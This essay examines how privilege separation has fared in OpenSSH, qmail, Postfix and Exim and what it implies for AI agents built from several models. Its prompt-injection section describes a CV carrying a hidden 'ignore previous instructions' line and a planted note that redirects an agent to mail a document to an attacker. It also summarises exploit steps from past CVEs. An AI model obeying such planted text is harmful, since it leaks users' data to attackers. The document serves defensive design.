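# How well privilege separation has held up in practice and what it implies for multi-model agents

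## What privilege separation is and how a split can fail

Privilege separation splits a program into parts with different powers, so that an attacker who breaks into one part does not gain control of the whole program. One part handles untrusted input and can do little else. Another part, usually smaller, holds the sensitive powers and checks each request before acting on it. Login servers, mail servers and web browsers use this method, and since 2023 developers have also applied it to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as email or a file store.

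Privilege separation builds on an older rule called least privilege, under which every program and user should operate with the fewest powers the job requires. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) point out in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* that this rule is limited because some jobs require great powers, and an attacker who takes over a program gets whatever powers its job requires.

### A server split in two

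A server that lets people log in over the internet must read packets from anyone who connects, before verifying who they are. It must also check passwords, so it needs access to the password file, which on a Unix system usually means running as the superuser, the account with power over the whole machine. If one process does both jobs, a single programming error in the packet-reading code can let a stranger take over that process by sending a malformed packet that overruns a memory buffer. The stranger can then read the password file and nearly everything else on the machine.

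Provos and colleagues divided such a server into two processes and built the design into the login server OpenSSH. The packet reader becomes the *unprivileged part*, which handles untrusted input and cannot do anything consequential. The password checker becomes the *privileged part*. When a user types a password, the packet reader sends the name and password to the password checker, which returns yes or no. The packet reader never has access to the file.

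The *boundary* is whatever enforces the split, in this case the operating system, which prevents one process from altering another's memory. The *interface* is the set of messages and values that the parts may exchange across the boundary. The *sandbox* is the set of restrictions on the unprivileged part. Here the packet reader runs under a user identity that nothing else uses, with an empty directory as its entire file system.

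The interface must be designed carefully, because an attacker who has taken over the packet reader can send anything through it. Provos and colleagues therefore keep secrets on the privileged side. When the server has to prove its identity with a private key, the packet reader submits a value, and the privileged part signs it and returns only the signature. The privileged part also tracks the stage of the login and accepts only the requests that belong to that stage.

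### Six outcomes

A *crossing* is an attack that starts in the unprivileged part and gains the powers of the privileged part. Attacks on split programs can also do damage without one, and some never touch the unprivileged part at all. Six labels cover the possibilities, and the login server gives an example of each:

- *Contained.* The attacker takes over the packet reader and finds an empty directory and no route to the password file.
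- *Crossed at the interface.* From the captured packet reader, the attacker sends a malformed request that triggers a second bug, this time in the password checker.
- *Privileged part hit directly.* An overlong password passes through a packet reader that is working normally and overruns a buffer in the password checker.
- *Layer underneath broken.* The attacker uses the captured packet reader to exploit a bug in the operating system, and with it the boundary itself.
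- *Harm done without a crossing.* The captured packet reader stays in its sandbox but uses up the machine's processor time, or opens connections to neighbouring machines that accept anything from the server's address.
- *Boundary missing or switched off.* An administrator disables the split to get an old add-on working, and the packet reader runs as the superuser again.

Provos and colleagues acknowledged several of these. They assumed that the system call interface was secure, left denial of service out of scope, and conceded that their design could not stop a compromised process from opening local network connections.

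Real bugs fall into the same categories. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, from May 2026, describes a sample of the flaws that AI models found in Firefox. The browser renders web pages in sandboxed processes, and a privileged parent process does the rest. One flaw gave attackers a route across the interface between them, because a compromised page process could exploit a timing error in its messages to the parent and make the parent use memory it had already freed. In another, a malicious domain-name server could make the parent read past the end of a buffer, with no page process involved.

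A user can cross a privilege boundary at the interface without a memory error. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics in it. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

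Hardy argues that this happened because the compiler ran with both its own permission and the user's, and had no way to specify which one a given write relied on. A *confused deputy* is a privileged component that an attacker causes to misuse its own authority in this way. Checking the form of a request does not help, since this request was well formed. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing file.

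### How to read a vulnerability record

Most evidence about which outcomes are common comes from public lists of bugs, which are easy to misread. The main list consists of CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), identifiers that software makers and other authorised bodies assign to reported flaws. Assigning an identifier does little to confirm the flaw. *Confusing Value with Enumeration* (Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,803 CVEs that researchers had claimed in papers at four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024. It found no public confirmation or fix from the software's maintainers for 34 per cent of them, and the maintainers had disputed 52.

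Few published vulnerabilities are known to have been used in attacks. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, cites a study that found evidence of exploitation for only 5 per cent of vulnerabilities. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In December 2024 it had 1,228 entries, about 0.5 per cent of the roughly 260,000 CVEs. The list understates the total because it covers only systems that matter to the US government and critical infrastructure, and it cannot include attacks that nobody noticed. Still, an entry on the list is better evidence than an ordinary CVE of how well a boundary holds up against attackers. So is a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that attackers used before a fix existed.

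Bug counts also depend on how hard people look. Christey and Martin, who maintained two large vulnerability databases, recall in *Buying Into the Bias* (2013) a single researcher who caused a spike in reports of one class of bug in August 2008, and a pair who did the same for one product from 2012. AI has since had the same effect on a far larger scale. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox through 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Across all software, Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* dataset shows 3,009 CVEs published in November 2025 and 17,223 in November 2026. In July, Epoch AI (2026) attributed some of the rise up to then to easier discovery and perhaps some to greater interest in looking. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, adds that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained scrutiny. So a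 browser with hundreds of recorded bugs may well be safer than an obscure server with ten.

Projects also differ in how many bugs they count under one CVE. Mozilla grouped 316 internally reported bugs in one Firefox release under three CVEs, while some browser makers assign none to bugs their own staff find. By contrast, Epoch AI notes that Linux's developers became a CVE numbering authority in February 2024 and then assigned CVEs to thousands of fixes carried back to older versions.

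The most awkward gap in the evidence on privilege separation is that its successes leave so little trace. A failed escape attempt doesn't produce a numbered vulnerability, and the machine's owner may never learn of it. Mozilla offers a rare view of such failures. After researchers repeatedly escaped the Firefox sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects in the parent process, the developers froze those objects by default. Logs of the later AI search contain many attempts to escape the same way, which the change blocked.

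The most useful figure is therefore a conditional one: given that the exposed part has fallen, how often does the rest fall? Write *E* for the event that the exposed part falls and *R* for the event that the rest falls. Then

P(R) = P(E) × P(R | E) + P(not E) × P(R | not E).

The second term covers attacks that hit the privileged part directly. Bugs in the exposed part mainly affect P(E). A split is meant to lower P(R | E), which equals 1 in an undivided program. If attackers captured the packet reader on ten servers and reached the password file on one of them, P(R | E) would be one in ten.

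Mozilla's search for sandbox escapes rightly assumes that the page process is already compromised. The AI model may even modify Firefox's source code, as long as the modified code runs only inside the sandbox. This kind of search provides a count of escapes, but not the share of real attackers who would find one, which depends on how much effort they can put in.

### Prompt injection and the memory bug

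*Prompt injection* is text planted in data that a language model reads, meant to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model treats part of it as an instruction.

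Something similar happens in the packet reader when a classic buffer overflow causes bytes that arrived as data to run as code. Processors and operating systems defend against this by preventing writes to memory that holds code and execution of memory that holds data, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) summarises. A model's context, the text it works from, has no such division. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes research on prompt injection as an attempt to build one, but judges that existing defences are not a robust boundary. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, likewise finds that defences reduce the risk only partly and that there is no general solution.

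David C thinks the comparison with older bugs is too comforting. A database engine can keep a query separate from the values inserted into it, but a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, and at that level instructions and data do not differ. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix. The weakness comes from how the model works, not from particular lines of code that a patch could remove, as with a memory bug.

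The consequences for a designer are much the same, though. Provos and colleagues assume that an attacker who finds a bug in the unprivileged process gains complete control of it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends similarly assuming that anyone who can insert text into a model's prompt controls all of its output, including any tool calls. In the notation above, P(E) for a model that reads hostile text is best set close to 1, and the agent's safety then depends almost entirely on what happens after the model is compromised.

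David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and puts more weight on limiting its powers than on filtering its input. One rule in the article, taken from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. For example, a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to send mail from the user's account, because the user wouldn't give a stranger that power.

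### Willison's two models

An assistant that can read email but never act on it is not much of an assistant. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way to keep both abilities by giving them to different models. The *privileged model* takes the user's request, plans, and can use tools. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text and has no tools. Between them sits a controller, which is ordinary software. A request to summarise the latest email runs as follows:

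1. The privileged model, which has seen only the user's request, instructs the controller to fetch the email and store it under the name $VAR1.
2. The privileged model then asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the actual text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the answer as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
4. The privileged model instructs the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller puts the text on the user's screen.

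The privileged model handles only the variable names, never their contents. In the older vocabulary, the controller enforces the boundary, the names make up most of the interface, and the quarantined model's lack of tools is the sandbox. Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model only has to sort a text into one of a fixed set of categories. The controller can then verify that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model. An attacker may still be able to make the quarantined model choose the wrong category, but cannot send the privileged model text of their own.

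*Twin Agent* (2026) traces this kind of defence to both Provos and colleagues and Willison. It points out that the privileged model makes its plan before the untrusted material is read, so the plan cannot take account of what the material contains. This works well for summarising an email but badly for software engineering, where an agent must keep looking at results and revising its approach.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. A poisoned summary could also persuade the user to paste private data into an attacker's website. But Willison thought the main alternative, asking the user to approve each action, was no better, and expected people to learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

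Two years later, Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reported another weakness from the Google DeepMind paper on CaMeL, an agent design that tracks where each value came from. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Text planted in the notes makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model, following its plan exactly, sends the document there. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) works through a related case in a formal model. The quarantined model drafts a reply to a stranger's email with access to the user's private notes, the injection makes it quote the notes, and the system sends the reply as planned.

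In both cases the private data is lost, but the attacker gains no action that the plan did not already contain, so the harm occurs without a crossing. Security researchers distinguish *control-flow integrity* from *data-flow integrity*. An agent has control-flow integrity if it takes only the actions laid down in a plan made from trusted input. It has data-flow integrity if the values it uses and the outcomes it reaches also stay within what the user authorised. Willison's pattern, correctly built, provides only control-flow integrity.

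## OpenSSH: a login server split in two

OpenSSH's developers adopted the design of Provos and colleagues in 2002 and publish the security bugs they fix, so the split can be judged against more than twenty years of recorded flaws in the server program, sshd. MIT CSAIL's lecture notes *Privilege separation in OpenSSH* confirm that the basic design is still in use.

### The monitor and its child

A listening process accepts each new connection and starts a copy of itself to handle it. The copy keeps the powers of root, the Unix superuser, and becomes the *monitor*. It then starts a *child* process, the packet reader described earlier, which confines itself to its empty directory and switches to its unused user identity. Only root can make either change, so the child cannot reverse them. From then on, the child handles everything that arrives from the network, including decompression and most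 of the encryption.

The child and the monitor share a private channel. Each request on it carries a length and a number for its type, and the monitor looks the type up in a short table of what it currently permits. The permitted requests change as the login proceeds:

1. At the start, the child may ask once for the numbers it needs to agree on an encryption key, and once for a signature that proves the server's identity.
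2. Once the connection is encrypted, the child may only ask whether a given user name is allowed to log in. The monitor remembers the name.
3. The child may then submit passwords or other proofs of identity, and the monitor answers yes or no.
4. After a successful login, a second table applies. It covers little more than renewing the encryption keys and opening a terminal.

If the child sends a request that the table does not permit, the monitor terminates. An attacker who has captured the child can reconnect and try again, but must break into a new child each time.

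The monitor also keeps its own copy of anything its decision depends on. Some login methods send the user a random challenge and check the response. The monitor generates that challenge itself, because an attacker who had captured the child could otherwise reuse an old challenge and its known answer.

MIT CSAIL lists what an attacker could still do from a compromised child process. The attacker could guess passwords, as anyone on the internet can, send spam from the server, or use up its memory. The one signature could also help the attacker impersonate the server on another connection, but not on later ones, because each needs a signature over fresh random values.

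The hardest step comes when a login succeeds, because the child must take on the user's identity and Unix does not let an unprivileged process do that. The child therefore packs up its encryption keys, packet counters and other session data, hands them to the monitor and exits. The monitor starts a new child with the user's identity, and the new child unpacks the data. Leaving the unpacking to the new child protects the monitor from corrupted data. In the original design, the compression data passed through memory shared by both processes. That code was complex and had bugs, and the developers removed it in 2016 by no longer compressing data before login.

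Opening a terminal also requires root on many systems. The monitor opens the terminal and passes the open file to the child over the channel, so the child can use the terminal without being able to open one itself. Provos and colleagues noted that some operating systems cannot pass open files between processes, so the separation on those systems has to end at login. This limitation resurfaced as a security bug in 2026.

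### What the split cost and what it would have stopped

Splitting OpenSSH required changing little of its existing code and barely slowed it. Provos and colleagues altered about 950 of its 44,000 lines and added about 3,000 new ones. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds with the split and 0.767 without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Copying a 10-megabyte file took 1.994 seconds with the split and 1.989 without it. The delay is small because bulk data never passes between the child and the monitor.

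With the encryption and compression libraries included, 67.7 per cent of the code lines ended up on the unprivileged side. The paper then looked back at five bugs that could give an attacker root on an undivided server:

- an integer overflow in code that was meant to detect an attack on the older SSH protocol
- an off-by-one error in the code for channels, the separate data streams within a connection
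- a memory error in the compression library zlib
- a bug in the code that passed on tickets for Kerberos, a network login system
- a flaw in challenge-response login

All five bugs were in code that runs without root after the split. Only people who had already logged in could exploit the channel and Kerberos bugs, and after the split doing so would give them no access beyond their own accounts. Anyone could exploit the others without logging in, but the attacker would now be confined to the empty directory. This includes the zlib bug, which no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. The developers did not know about some of the five when they wrote the split, so they had not designed it around those bugs.

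Provos and colleagues estimated from the share of unprivileged lines that two thirds of future errors should not give an attacker extra privileges, if errors are spread fairly evenly through the code. They called this a back-of-the-envelope estimate.

### Two decades of bugs by outcome

OpenSSH's security page makes it possible to check that estimate. The three sshd bugs it lists for 2002 are all among the five above, so a fair test starts with the next entry, from September 2003. The count in the table follows these rules:

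- It includes each distinct bug in sshd and each weakness in the SSH protocol that affects the server. It leaves out bugs in the client and in separate tools such as scp and ssh-agent.
- Where an entry does not name a program, the feature it describes decides.
- A bug counts as a direct hit on the privileged part if it gives an attacker access for which they hold no credentials, without a captured child. If the server merely applies one of its rules wrongly to someone who has logged in or still needs a valid password, the bug counts as harm without a crossing.

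The page has no entries after April 2025, so the count for 2026 uses the CVE records collected by stack.watch. By early November there were 28 for OpenSSH, 17 of which concern the server.

| Outcome | Security page, September 2003 to April 2025 | CVE records, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contained | 1 | 0 |
| Crossed at the interface | 1 | 0 |
| Privileged part hit directly | 2 | 1 |
| Layer underneath broken | 0 | 0 |
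| Harm done without a crossing | 13 | 14 |
| Boundary missing or switched off | 1 | 2 |
| Entry too brief to place | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 17 |

These are outcomes each bug made possible. For nearly all of the bugs, there is no public sign that anyone used them in an attack.

The largest group consists mostly of bugs that made sshd apply its rules wrongly. In 2025, for example, an option meant to disable all connection forwarding left two kinds working. A bug from 2015 let an attacker bypass the limit on login attempts and, as SecurityWeek reported, try up to 10,000 passwords within the two minutes allowed for logging in. Privilege separation doesn't protect against such bugs, because an attacker can exploit them without taking over a process. The group also includes several ways of exhausting the server's memory or processor, and two weaknesses in the SSH protocol itself.

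The zero for broken layers underneath is misleading, because people report kernel bugs against the kernel, so they never appear on OpenSSH's page. When Provos and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of a flaw in a system call on OpenBSD, the operating system whose developers also maintain OpenSSH. It allowed an attacker to run code inside the kernel, and a captured child could have used such a flaw to escape. A CVE from 2023 describes an attack on the hardware, one layer below the kernel. Someone with an account on the same machine repeatedly accesses memory cells until it flips a neighbouring bit that records whether the monitor accepted a password. OpenSSH's developers dispute the entry, arguing that an application cannot be responsible for hardware faults.

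The page also omits some bugs that matter here, including two 2015 flaws in the monitor and a 2024 flaw in the child. CVE records also contain errors. Miller (2024), an OpenSSH developer, complained on the oss-security mailing list about the records for two bugs found that summer. One attributed a flaw to OpenSSH, although it existed only in Red Hat's versions and in systems using Red Hat's patch. The other listed only Red Hat systems as affected by a flaw in OpenSSH itself.

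### Flaws in the monitor

An attacker who has captured the child needs a second bug to get further, and three such bugs in the monitor are on record. The first, CVE-2006-5794, weakened the monitor's check that a login had succeeded, so a captured child could fake one. Mraz (2006) fixed this in a patch for Fedora Linux by changing three lines so that the monitor properly recognised a failed key verification. OpenSSH's developers knew of no bug that would have let an attacker capture the child.

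Some servers ran OpenSSH without privilege separation. OpenPKG (2006), a project that packaged software for many kinds of Unix, said in its advisory on this bug that its version left privilege separation off by default "for portability reasons". An attacker who exploited a bug in the packet-handling code of those servers could gain root directly, without first capturing a child process.

The other two monitor flaws, from 2015, were in the support for PAM, the framework through which Linux and some other systems plug in different login methods. Jodeit's *CVE request* (2015) describes both. With CVE-2015-6563, an attacker who had taken over the child and held a valid account could log in as another user. CVE-2015-6564 was a use-after-free, meaning that the monitor kept using memory it had already released. Canonical's *CVE-2015-6564* (2015) traces it to a request from the child to clean up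 PAM data, which the monitor accepted earlier in the login than it should have. The table of permitted requests is meant to prevent this kind of mistake, but it works only if the developers get the order right for every request. Both flaws affected only the portable edition of OpenSSH, which adapts the program to systems other than OpenBSD.

Neither flaw is useful to an attacker who does not already control the child, so the case for giving them CVE numbers was not obvious. The reasoning recorded on oss-sec was that an attacker might control the child's user identity through another bug or an administrator's mistake. In the notation introduced earlier, a monitor flaw raises P(R | E), the chance that the rest is compromised once the exposed part has been.

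The clearest contained bug on the security page was on the unprivileged side of the boundary. In February 2023 the developers fixed an error in release 9.1 that made sshd free the same memory twice. Anyone could trigger it over the network before logging in. The developers did not believe it was exploitable, and pointed out that the unprivileged process is confined to an empty directory and, on most major systems, sandboxed as well. Nobody is known to have taken over the unprivileged process through this bug, so it is only a prediction that the damage would have been contained.

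### The two races of 2024

In July 2024 the security company Qualys published *regreSSHion*, which describes a way to gain root through sshd without capturing the child. The attack exploits a race condition, a bug that depends on two events happening at almost the same moment. If a client has not logged in within 120 seconds, an alarm interrupts whatever sshd is doing to record the timeout in the system log. On Linux systems with the usual C library, glibc, the logging code allocates memory. If the alarm interrupts sshd partway through another allocation, it can leave sshd's memory records in a state that the attacker can exploit.

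The attacker aimed for this moment by sending a public key and holding back its last byte until just before the deadline. In the older version whose timing Qualys explains in detail, the child parses the key and forwards it to the privileged process, which parses it again. The alarm also runs in privileged code, which has no sandbox, so winning the race gives the attacker root.

The attack needed about 10,000 tries against a 32-bit 2024 version of Debian Linux. The server allowed 100 connections every 120 seconds, so this many tries would take three to four hours. The attacker also has to guess where the C library sits in memory and is right only half the time, so the average is six to eight hours. Qualys tested only virtual machines on a mostly stable network, and had not finished an attack on 64-bit systems, where the guessing is much harder. OpenBSD was immune because it has used a safer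 logging function since 2001.

Mark Dowd had reported the bug, now CVE-2024-6387, in 2006, and OpenSSH 4.4 fixed it. Fourteen years later, in October 2020, a developer reorganising the logging code accidentally deleted the line that held the fix. Qualys also got root, in about a week, on the first Debian release that had privilege separation on by default, so this way around the separation had existed from the start.

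A week later, after reviewing the Qualys findings, Solar Designer (2024) announced a second race condition, CVE-2024-6409, on the same mailing list. This time the alarm interrupted the child. OpenSSH's own code was safe in practice, but Red Hat had added a patch for audit logs that made the program free memory during the alarm. The flaw affected Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and some Fedora releases. Solar Designer rated its immediate impact lower because the child has reduced privileges. Nobody had tried to exploit it.

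The two bugs are almost a controlled comparison, because they involve the same kind of mistake in the same alarm code and differ mainly in which process it affects. An attacker could use the bug in the privileged process to get root in hours, while the bug in the child could at most have given them a confined process from which they would still have had to escape.

### More programs, and a search with AI

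OpenSSH's developers have since divided sshd further. Release 9.8, which fixed the first race in July 2024, moved the handling of each connection into a program called sshd-session and left sshd to listen for new ones. Release 10.0 moved the code for the login stage again, into sshd-auth (OpenSSH, 2025). Until then, the exposed child had also contained the code for the rest of the connection, including parts that run only after login. It now contains only the code that login requires, in a separate address space, and the system unloads that code when login is complete.

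On Linux, sshd sandboxes the child by using a kernel feature called seccomp to restrict which system calls it can make. Before release 10.4, from July 2026, if the sandbox failed to start, sshd logged an error and continued without it, so that it could run on systems that lacked seccomp. The new release treats this failure as fatal, and administrators who want to run without the sandbox must choose that when building the program (OpenSSH, 2026). It is unknown how many servers had been running without the sandbox. The release also added stricter checks on the session data passed between the separated processes.

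In the notes for release 10.5, from August 11, 2026, the OpenSSH developers said they had received a large number of security reports made by AI models or with their help (OpenSSH, 2026). They welcomed the reports, though many turned out to have no security impact under realistic assumptions. They had also seen different researchers independently find a bug that an AI tool had already identified. They concluded that attackers could probably find the same bugs, and decided to release fixes more often instead of saving them for the next planned version.

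In that release, sshd began parsing a public key only after checking that it accepts that type, a change suggested by Christopher Rohlf of Anthropic. Previously it parsed the key first, so a stranger could reach the parsing code before login even for key types the administrator had disabled.

The search has so far produced many CVEs but no way to cross from the child to the monitor. None of the 17 server CVEs from 2026 describes a memory error that would let a stranger run code in the child, and none describes a flaw in the monitor that a captured child could exploit. The two use-after-free bugs among the year's 28 CVEs are both in the client. This is better evidence for the interface than the quiet years before it, because many more people and tools were looking for bugs.

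Two CVEs from October 2026 concern boundaries that were missing on particular systems, and the OpenSSH (2026) release notes for version 10.6 confirm both. CVE-2026-106588 affects macOS builds that use version 27 or later of Apple's development kit, which no longer contains the function that sshd's sandbox relied on. OpenSSH's developers found no obvious replacement. In these builds, the processes are still separate, but the child has no sandbox.

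CVE-2026-106589 is the limitation that Provos and colleagues described in 2003. On a few old systems, including QNX 6 and SCO OpenServer 5, sshd cannot pass an open terminal between processes, so the process that serves a logged-in user keeps root. A user could ask this process to forward a connection, and it would act as a confused deputy, using root's authority to open network ports or local sockets that the user could not have opened alone. Release 10.6 disables the two options involved, and the developers plan to drop support for these systems unless someone finds an alternative. Both CVEs have low severity scores, 3.1 and 2.9 out of 10.

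### A password of 257 bytes

Stack.watch shows one OpenSSH flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, a failure of the password check. CVE-2026-123158, published on November 5, 2026, lets an attacker log in to some Linux systems by sending a very long password, even though the child process works normally.

Alpine Linux's *Security advisory* (2026) explains how sshd can accept a password for an account that has none. Alpine is a small Linux distribution that uses the musl C library. Its standard OpenSSH package does not use PAM, so sshd checks a password by hashing it with the C library and comparing the result with the hash stored for the account. An account with no password has an asterisk in place of a hash. When a password is longer than 256 bytes, musl returns an asterisk to report an error. The two asterisks match, so sshd accepts the login.

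The attack takes one connection and works every time, provided that password logins are on and at least one other account on the machine has an ordinary password hash. Default settings keep the attacker from logging in directly as root, but Alpine's official tiny-cloud images, which are ready-made systems for cloud servers, include a standard user who can become root without a password.

OpenSSH's developers learned of the flaw one day and released a workaround the next. In *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (Hansteen, 2026), Miller explains that AI agents had recently rediscovered several bugs, sometimes within hours, so keeping a fix secret for long mainly helps attackers. *OpenSSH SSHole (CVE-2026-123158)* (RodHat, 2026) relays a report in The Hacker News that a security firm saw the first attempt to exploit the flaw less than nine hours after the CVE appeared. The firm also confirmed that an attacker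 could get root on an Alpine machine set up as a decoy. The same report traces the flaw to a 2016 fix for an unrelated bug that revealed which user names existed.

OpenSSH's developers say the root cause lies in musl, which returned the misleading asterisk. The flaw still counts as a direct hit, because the musl function runs inside the privileged process and the boundary between the processes held. The root-level failures of 2006, 2024 and 2026 all fall under the second term of the earlier formula, which covers direct hits.

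### Were two thirds of the bugs harmless?

Taken literally, the estimate holds up well. Of the 21 bugs on the security page since 2003, 14 could not have given an attacker the monitor's powers, and three are described too briefly to tell. The share that could not is between 67 and 81 per cent. In 2026 it was 14 out of 17, or 82 per cent.

Most of these bugs, however, would not give an attacker root on an undivided server either. A forwarding option that fails to switch off is one example. Provos and colleagues had in mind errors such as buffer overflows, which let an attacker take over the process in which they occur. The page has only three clear cases since 2003: the double free of 2023, which was in the child, and the alarm race in privileged code, counted once in 2006 and again in 2024. If the three unplaced bugs were also of this kind, the harmless share would be between one in six and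 four in six. Adding the two relevant bugs that the page omits, the PAM use-after-free and the Red Hat race, gives between two and five out of eight. Two thirds is at the top of the first range and just above the second, and there are too few bugs to conclude more.

Counting lines also treats every privileged line as equally dangerous. In the 2003 version, authentication took 803 lines, about 3 per cent of the total, yet the only OpenSSH flaw on CISA's list arose in authentication. Further splitting could not remove this danger, because whichever process decides that a password is correct can let an attacker in.

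## Mail servers: qmail and Postfix compared with Exim

Several mail servers do the same job with different structures, so they allow a rough comparison of how divided and undivided designs fared over the same years, which OpenSSH's record cannot provide. A mail server accepts messages from strangers over SMTP, the internet's mail protocol, and queues them. It then delivers each one to a local user or passes it to another server. Local delivery needs the most privilege. Users own their mailboxes and can set programs to run on incoming mail, so some part of the server must be able to act as any user on the machine.

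### Many processes or one program

Daniel J. Bernstein started writing qmail in 1995 because he was sick of the security holes in Sendmail, the dominant mail server of the time. Bernstein (2007), in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, describes the programs that share the work:

- qmail-smtpd receives mail from the network.
- qmail-send watches the queue and starts deliveries.
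- qmail-local delivers mail to a user on the machine and runs under that user's identity.
- qmail-remote sends mail to other servers and runs under an account called qmailr.

The qmail programs run as separate processes that exchange data through pipes and files and cannot access each other's variables. Running them as different users also saved code. Sendmail had its own routines, with quite a few bugs, for checking whether a user could read a file of delivery instructions and for remembering whose instructions they were. In qmail, the operating system does this checking because qmail-local already runs as the user. This design requires one extra process per delivery.

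Postfix, written by Wietse Venema, has a similar structure. One process receives mail from remote senders, another cleans up each message and writes it to the queue, and a queue manager passes it to one of several delivery programs. Most of these processes run under an unprivileged account called postfix.

Exim puts all of its mail handling in one program file, which starts with root privileges no matter who runs it. The code that talks to remote senders gives up those privileges and runs under an account called exim, which creates a partial boundary. But by default Exim delivers mail as root, and it also works as root inside log and queue directories that the exim account owns.

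### A command in an email address

Exim lets administrators write configuration templates that it fills in for each message, and a template can run a command and insert its output. From version 4.87, released in April 2016, the delivery code also treated the recipient's address as a template when certain deliveries failed, so an attacker could put a command in an address and Exim would run it as root. Qualys' *The Return of the WIZard* (2019) describes this flaw, CVE-2019-10149, which involves no memory corruption.

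Anyone with an account on the machine could exploit it at once. From outside it was harder, because Exim's default settings reject recipients who are not local users. Qualys got around this with a bounce, the notice that a server returns when it cannot deliver a message:

1. The attacker sends an undeliverable message and puts the command in the *sender's* address, at a domain the attacker controls.
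2. Exim connects to the attacker's server to return the bounce.
3. The attacker's server keeps the connection open for seven days by sending one byte every four minutes, then refuses the bounce.
4. Exim next processes its queue, finds that the bounce is too old, gives up on it and runs the command in the address.

Some common changes to the default settings made the attack immediate. With or without those changes, the attacker attacked the privileged part directly, without taking over the receiving code, which worked normally.

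Exim's developers fixed the bug in February 2019 but did not recognise it as a security problem, so most operating systems still shipped the vulnerable code when Qualys disclosed it in June. Trend Micro's *Hacker Groups Pounce on Millions of Vulnerable Exim Servers* reported attacks by several groups. CISA's *NSA Releases Advisory on Sandworm Actors Exploiting an Exim Vulnerability* (2020) reported that Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, had been exploiting the flaw since at least August 2019. The NSA said the unit used it to add privileged users, disable network security settings and run further scripts. By May 2020, half of all Exim servers still ran a vulnerable version, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Hacking group Sandworm, linked with Russian military intelligence, has exploited an Exim*.

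### From the exim account to root

Qualys' *21Nails* (2021) reports 21 more flaws in Exim, 10 remote and 11 local. Unless the advisory notes otherwise, they affect every version since at least 2004. Qualys wrote working exploits for seven. Two of these let a remote attacker run code as the exim user without logging in, on certain versions, and a third gave root directly to a remote attacker who could log in to the mail server.

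An attacker who had captured the exim account could then become root through Exim's log directory. The exim account owns that directory, so the attacker could replace a log file with a link to the system's password file, then start Exim with a malformed option containing a line that defined a new root account. Exim, running as root, followed the link and wrote its error message, including that line, to the password file. This makes Exim a confused deputy, and the attack is a crossing at the interface, which here is a shared directory. For an attacker who knew this method, P(R | E), the probability that the rest is compromised once the exposed part has been, was close to 1. Qualys notes that a very similar attack on Debian's version of Exim dates from 2016.

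### qmail's fifteen-year-old bug

In 1997, Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in qmail. Georgi Guninski reported three in 2005. Each relied on making qmail handle so much data that a 32-bit number overflowed. Bernstein rejected the claim, arguing that nobody gives gigabytes of memory to a qmail-smtpd process. The standard startup scripts did limit its memory, to about 7 megabytes on Debian.

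Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) shows that this answer missed qmail-local, which runs the same code and which strangers can reach by sending mail. None of the packages Qualys examined limited qmail-local's memory, though all of them limited qmail-smtpd's. A message with a header line of nearly 4 gigabytes made qmail-local copy the line into a buffer of about 512 megabytes. By choosing the recipient, the attacker could then run commands as any user except root and a few system accounts.

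Bernstein replied that he ran every qmail service under a memory limit and recommended that others do the same. Qualys told Guninski that Bernstein paid no bounty because he thought the flaw was in the operating systems' startup scripts.

Qualys also found two flaws in qmail-verify, a third-party add-on that checks whether recipients exist and is included in Debian's package. It should have rejected the strange address the attack needed, but accepted it if the attacker left off the domain. It also ran as root and let a local user find out whether a file existed in a directory the user could not read.

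Postfix avoids some of the danger of integer overflows because the program itself limits the size and number of objects in memory. In May 2026, Wietse Venema (2026) fixed several missing overflow checks that an AI model had found, and noted that attackers were unlikely to trigger the overflows because of these limits.

### Postfix and Exim in 2026

Postfix had security bugs before 2026. CVE-2008-2936 let local users on some systems gain root through the delivery program, and CVE-2011-1720 was a memory error in the receiving process that might have let a remote attacker run code there, without root. Qualys, using the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's security team searched Postfix much more thoroughly in 2026, and both reported long lists of bugs. AI seems to have found bugs in Exim too, since Harris (2026), in *security release for Exim*, credits two of them to the uncredited authors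 whose works went into "the training corpus".

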